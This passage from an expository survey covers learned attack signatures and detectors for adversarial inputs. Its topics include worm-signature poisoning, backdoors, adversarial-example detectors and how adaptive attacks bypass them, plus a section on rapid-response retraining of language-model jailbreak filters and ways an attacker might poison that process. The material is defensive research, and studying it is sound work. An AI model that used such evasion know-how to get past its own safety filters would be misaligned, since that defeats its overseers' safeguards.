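When the samples came from two different worms, Polygraph grouped similar samples and built a signature for each group. It merged groups only if the combined signature kept false positives acceptably low. Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, later pointed out that some vulnerabilities do not meet an assumption behind Polygraph.

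### Samples designed to mislead

A learner trained on attack samples relies on data that the attacker wrote. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker can mislead Polygraph even if every sample has the correct label.

Suppose the attacker has n irrelevant features and includes each one in a given copy with probability p. After s samples, each feature has a probability of p^s of having appeared in all of them, so about n·p^s irrelevant features enter the signature. A new copy has to contain all of these to match. The expected share of copies that the signature misses is therefore

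1 − p^(n·p^s)

With 400 features and p = 0.995, the signature misses about 85% of new copies after 10 samples, 52% after 200 and 1.3% after 1,000. The defender eventually gets a good signature, but the worm keeps spreading in the meantime.

An attacker can delay defenders further by including all the irrelevant features at first, then dropping one each time defenders update the signature. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that could infect a million computers. Defenders stopped it after 4,990 infections when it didn't use this trick, but it infected 330,000 computers when it did, even though the model assumed that every update reached all defenders instantly.

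Polygraph's third type of signature gives each feature a score and raises an alarm when the total for the features present exceeds a threshold. It resists both tricks, because a match doesn't require every feature. But an attacker can give the worm some features that also occur together in a small share of ordinary traffic. If that traffic scores higher than the worm, any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks harmless requests.

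Newsome and colleagues suggest analysing what each feature does before including it in a signature. Delta debugging is one way to do this for a classifier. Polygraph compares samples to remove features that only some variants use, and delta debugging complements this by removing features that the attack never needed.

### What a classifier has in place of a vulnerability

A vulnerability signature requires a condition that the defender can check from the program's behaviour, and Brumley and colleagues assume that the defender already has one. A neural network has no obvious condition of this kind. It performs the same kinds of arithmetic on an attacked image as on a clean one, and none of it is unsafe in itself. The output is an error only because it differs from the correct label, which the defender doesn't know.

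A signature that lists every minimal change catches every successful attack, but it also matches every genuine input that the classifier labels "no". For the earlier rule, a AND (b OR c), the minimal changes are {a} and {b, c}. Every input labelled "no" matches at least one of them, whether or not anyone tampered with it, so the signature only repeats the classifier's decision. A useful signature needs some evidence of tampering besides the flip itself.

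A defender can replace the missing condition with "some input within a small distance has a different class", which they can check without the correct label. Counter-Attack uses this condition, but an input's distance to the decision boundary is an imperfect sign of tampering.

A backdoor is the closest equivalent to a software vulnerability, because someone planted a particular shortcut in the model. A description of the trigger is still only an exploit signature, since other patterns may lead to the same class. A description of the model's internal response could cover more of these patterns, but it would have to exclude the responses to genuine members of that class.

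A broad signature for a classifier depends on a guess about what different attacks have in common, and the main ways of broadening signatures are based on different guesses.

### Combining narrow signatures

An analyst can reduce the same attack several times, removing parts in a different order each time, and keep every minimal change found. This works if attackers use the changes that the analyst's search finds, which is a strong assumption when thousands of equally small changes can flip the same prediction.

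Each additional signature can also raise more false alarms. Suppose an analyst has 19 signatures, and each flags 0.1% of clean inputs. Together they could flag up to 1.9%. To guarantee a total of no more than 0.1%, the analyst would have to limit each to about 0.005%, and each would then miss more attacks.

Separate detectors can still work better than one detector trained on everything. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, tested this on five attacks that corrupt training images so that a model later misclassifies a chosen picture. Training a single detector on ten samples of each of two attacks reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 21.8% to 13.9%. Training a separate detector on each attack's samples, and removing an image if either detector flagged it, reduced the rate to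 9.7% but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by one percentage point.

### Training on several attacks

The same study also covered ordinary adversarial examples. Its method, SimCat, uses a network already trained without labels to turn each image into 2,048 numbers. A linear rule then uses these numbers to separate clean images from attacked ones. This approach is based on the assumption that many kinds of attack shift the numbers in similar ways. Because only the linear rule needs training, a few examples are enough for a useful detector. Trained on five pairs of clean and attacked house-number images, SimCat was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

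Moayeri and Feizi then tested detectors on attacks that were not in their training data, using eight attacks on ImageNet.

| Attacks in training | Attacked images in total | Average accuracy on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One, with 100 images | 100 | 64.7% |
| Seven, with 5 images each | 35 | 66.5% |
| Seven, with 20 images each | 140 | 71.1% |

Detectors trained on 35 images from seven attacks did slightly better than those trained on 100 images from one, so variety mattered more than quantity. Detectors trained on a single attack averaged between 50.2% and 69.2% on the others, depending on which attack was used for training.

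The averages don't show how badly the detectors did on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier. When this attack was the unseen one, accuracy was 51.5% with five images from each of the other attacks and 51.1% with twenty, barely better than guessing. The training set covered many algorithms and several ways of altering an image, but the other seven attacks used the largest of three perturbation budgets, so the detectors may have learned to recognise large changes.

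### Simulating attacks that nobody has seen

Instead of collecting more attacks, a defender can generate artificial ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, start from a single common attack, such as FGSM, and proceed as follows:

1. They collect the attack's perturbations and fit a multivariate normal distribution to them, described by an average and a table of how the pixel values vary together.
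2. For each batch of training images, they randomly shift the average and the table, and draw new noise from the result.
3. They keep the noise only in visually prominent parts of the image with fine detail, where attacks that use image generators tend to make their changes.
4. They add this noise to half of the images and train a detector to distinguish the two halves.

The method assumes that the noise from each attack is roughly normally distributed and that these distributions lie close together. If so, random shifts around one attack should eventually cover the others.

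The paper's theorem supports this idea less than it seems to. Two distributions count as "proximal" if the distance between them is below some positive number, which is true of any two distributions a finite distance apart. The idea depends on whether the shifts used in training reach as far as a new attack, and only experiments can show that. The normal distribution also describes FGSM poorly, because FGSM's changes are nearly all the same size.

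The experiments are still encouraging. On 100 ImageNet classes, with changes of up to 4/255, the detector's AUC was between 0.986 and 0.994 for eight attacks, including AutoAttack. An earlier detector, EPSAD, did slightly better on six of the eight, but took 397 seconds to check 100 images, compared with about 5 seconds for the new one. We can't tell from these AUCs how many attacks the new detector would catch at a very low false-positive rate.

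### Retraining when an attack appears

A defender can also accept that some attacks will succeed at first, and try to learn from each one before other attackers copy it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. In their system, a language model acting as a filter checked each prompt before the main model saw it.

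The researchers used six jailbreak strategies and gave the defender as little as one successful example of each. The defence with the best results had three steps:

1. Another language model summarised the strategy behind the example and made 1,000 attempts to write similar prompts about different harmful requests.
2. The researchers trained the filter on these prompts, together with an equal number of harmless ones.
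3. They adjusted the filter's threshold so that, on the training data, the system refused as many harmless requests as before.

They tested the filter on new prompts that used the same strategies, and on altered versions of each strategy that the defender had not seen. Averaged over three main models, retraining cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for the altered ones. If half of the prompts in each group had succeeded before retraining, about 0.2% of those using the same strategies and 3.3% of those using altered ones would succeed afterwards.

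The generated prompts accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Writing the prompts with the strongest language model instead of the weakest reduced the success rate by about 40%, so the number of prompts mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them.

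Peng and colleagues also tested regular expressions, which are closer to traditional signatures. A language model wrote expressions that matched the examples and the generated prompts but not a set of harmless prompts. With one example per strategy, these cut the success of the same strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained filter did. Both methods learned from the same generated prompts, so a signature's breadth depends on its form as well as on the data used to build it.

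All five defences in the study refused more harmless requests than the original system. The retrained filter had the smallest increase, which Peng and colleagues describe as minimal. The increase may be larger for requests from other sources, because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers suggest that the filter did well partly because it had adapted to that collection.

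Rapid response has to let some attacks through before it can learn from them, so it suits cases where a single failure does limited harm. Someone also has to notice the successful attacks. The main models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact factors may not apply to newer ones.

The researchers chose the altered strategies in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the retrained filter and respond to it. An attacker could also try to exploit the learning process, as in *Paragraph*, by filling early prompts with irrelevant features and leaving them out of later ones. The generated prompts imitate the example's style and structure, so they might copy these features too. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it, but they did not test any such attacks.

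### The price of breadth

A broader signature usually matches more clean inputs as well. Suppose 10 million inputs include 1,000 attacks. A narrow signature might catch 90% of the variant it came from and 10% of every other variant, while flagging 0.01% of clean inputs, or about 1,000. A broad signature might catch 85% of every variant, or 850 attacks in total, but flag 1% of clean inputs, or about 100,000.

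| | Narrow signature | Broad signature |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, if half use the original variant | 500 | 150 |
| Missed attacks, if none do | 900 | 150 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 99,990 |

While half of the attackers use the original variant, the broad signature catches 350 more attacks and raises 98,990 more false alarms, or about 283 per extra attack. It is worth using only if a missed attack does more than 283 times as much harm as a false alarm. If all the attackers switch to other variants, the ratio falls to 132, so the broad signature is more useful when attackers adapt quickly.

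The comparison can change if both signatures have the same false-positive rate. Suppose the defender raises the broad signature's threshold until it flags 0.01% of clean inputs, and it then catches only 30% of attacks, or 300. The narrow signature would catch 500 while half of the attackers use the original variant, but only 100 once they have all switched.

A defender can reduce false alarms by running a slower second test only on the inputs that the broad signature flags. In this example, it flags 100,840 inputs, about 1% of the total. If the second test catches 90% of the attacks among them and clears 99% of the clean inputs, the two together catch 765 attacks with about 1,000 false alarms. The narrow signature raises about as many false alarms but misses far more attacks. In practice, the second test may do worse, because clean inputs that trigger one detector may be more likely to trigger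 another.

### Adaptive attacks

All the detection rates in this example apply to attackers who don't optimise against the signature. When attackers do, rates measured on fixed attacks can be badly misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods.

An attack optimised against both the classifier and the SimCat detector reduced SimCat's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.2% to 39.3%. After Moayeri and Feizi trained SimCat on attacks of this kind, its accuracy against them rose to 71.7%. The detector can therefore learn to resist one adaptive attack, but a different one might still succeed.

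Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt detectors that seem to stop every attack. Tramèr proves that, if computing time is unlimited, detectors can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as classifiers can, even though a detector only has to reject an attacked input, not work out its correct label.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a clean input up to a distance ε if it labels that input correctly and, for every perturbation up to size ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the result. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that always answers and is robust up to ε/2:

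1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for another input within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives there.

Suppose a clean picture of a cat lies at 0 on a line and ε is 2. The detector labels inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 as "cat" and rejects all others within a distance of 2 from the clean picture. An attacker moves the picture to 1, where the detector rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 2, finds accepted inputs between 0 and 0.5, and labels the picture "cat".

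This always works within the stated distance. The attacker has moved the input by at most ε/2, so the search can reach the clean original, which the detector accepts. The search moves the input by at most another ε/2, so everything it finds lies within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts an input with the wrong label.

Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% error rate on clean images and wrongly rejected at most 20% of them. It missed at most 19% of attacks with L2 perturbations of up to 4. Even if these errors never overlapped, the system would handle at least 56% of images correctly. The proof then implies that some classifier has at least 56% accuracy against perturbations of up to 2, whereas the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

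Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best available at the time, although none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. The margin was sometimes small, as with the detector by Yu and colleagues, which implied an accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. Tramèr attributes the larger margins mainly to the fact that most designers had tested only fixed attacks, and several detectors later failed against stronger ones.

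The proof doesn't show that the 12 results are wrong. The search in step 2 is intractable for a typical neural network, so nobody can use the constructed classifier in practice. Unlimited computing time might also make much more robust classifiers possible. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because the main obstacle seems to be a lack of training data. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training achieves perfect robust accuracy on the training images but fails on new ones. This evidence only covers current methods, so the proof is best used as a plausibility check.

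The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different class to any other input within ε/2. Counter-Attack does the same when its search is exact. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

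Tramèr's result also limits how broad a detector can be. Earlier work had shown that, for some tasks, a classifier can't be highly robust to several types of perturbation at once, and Tramèr points out that the same trade-off applies to detectors. Training on more norms may therefore weaken a detector against some of the attacks it already handled. The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. The proof also has little bearing on jailbreaks, since a jailbreak doesn't have to be a small change to a harmless prompt.
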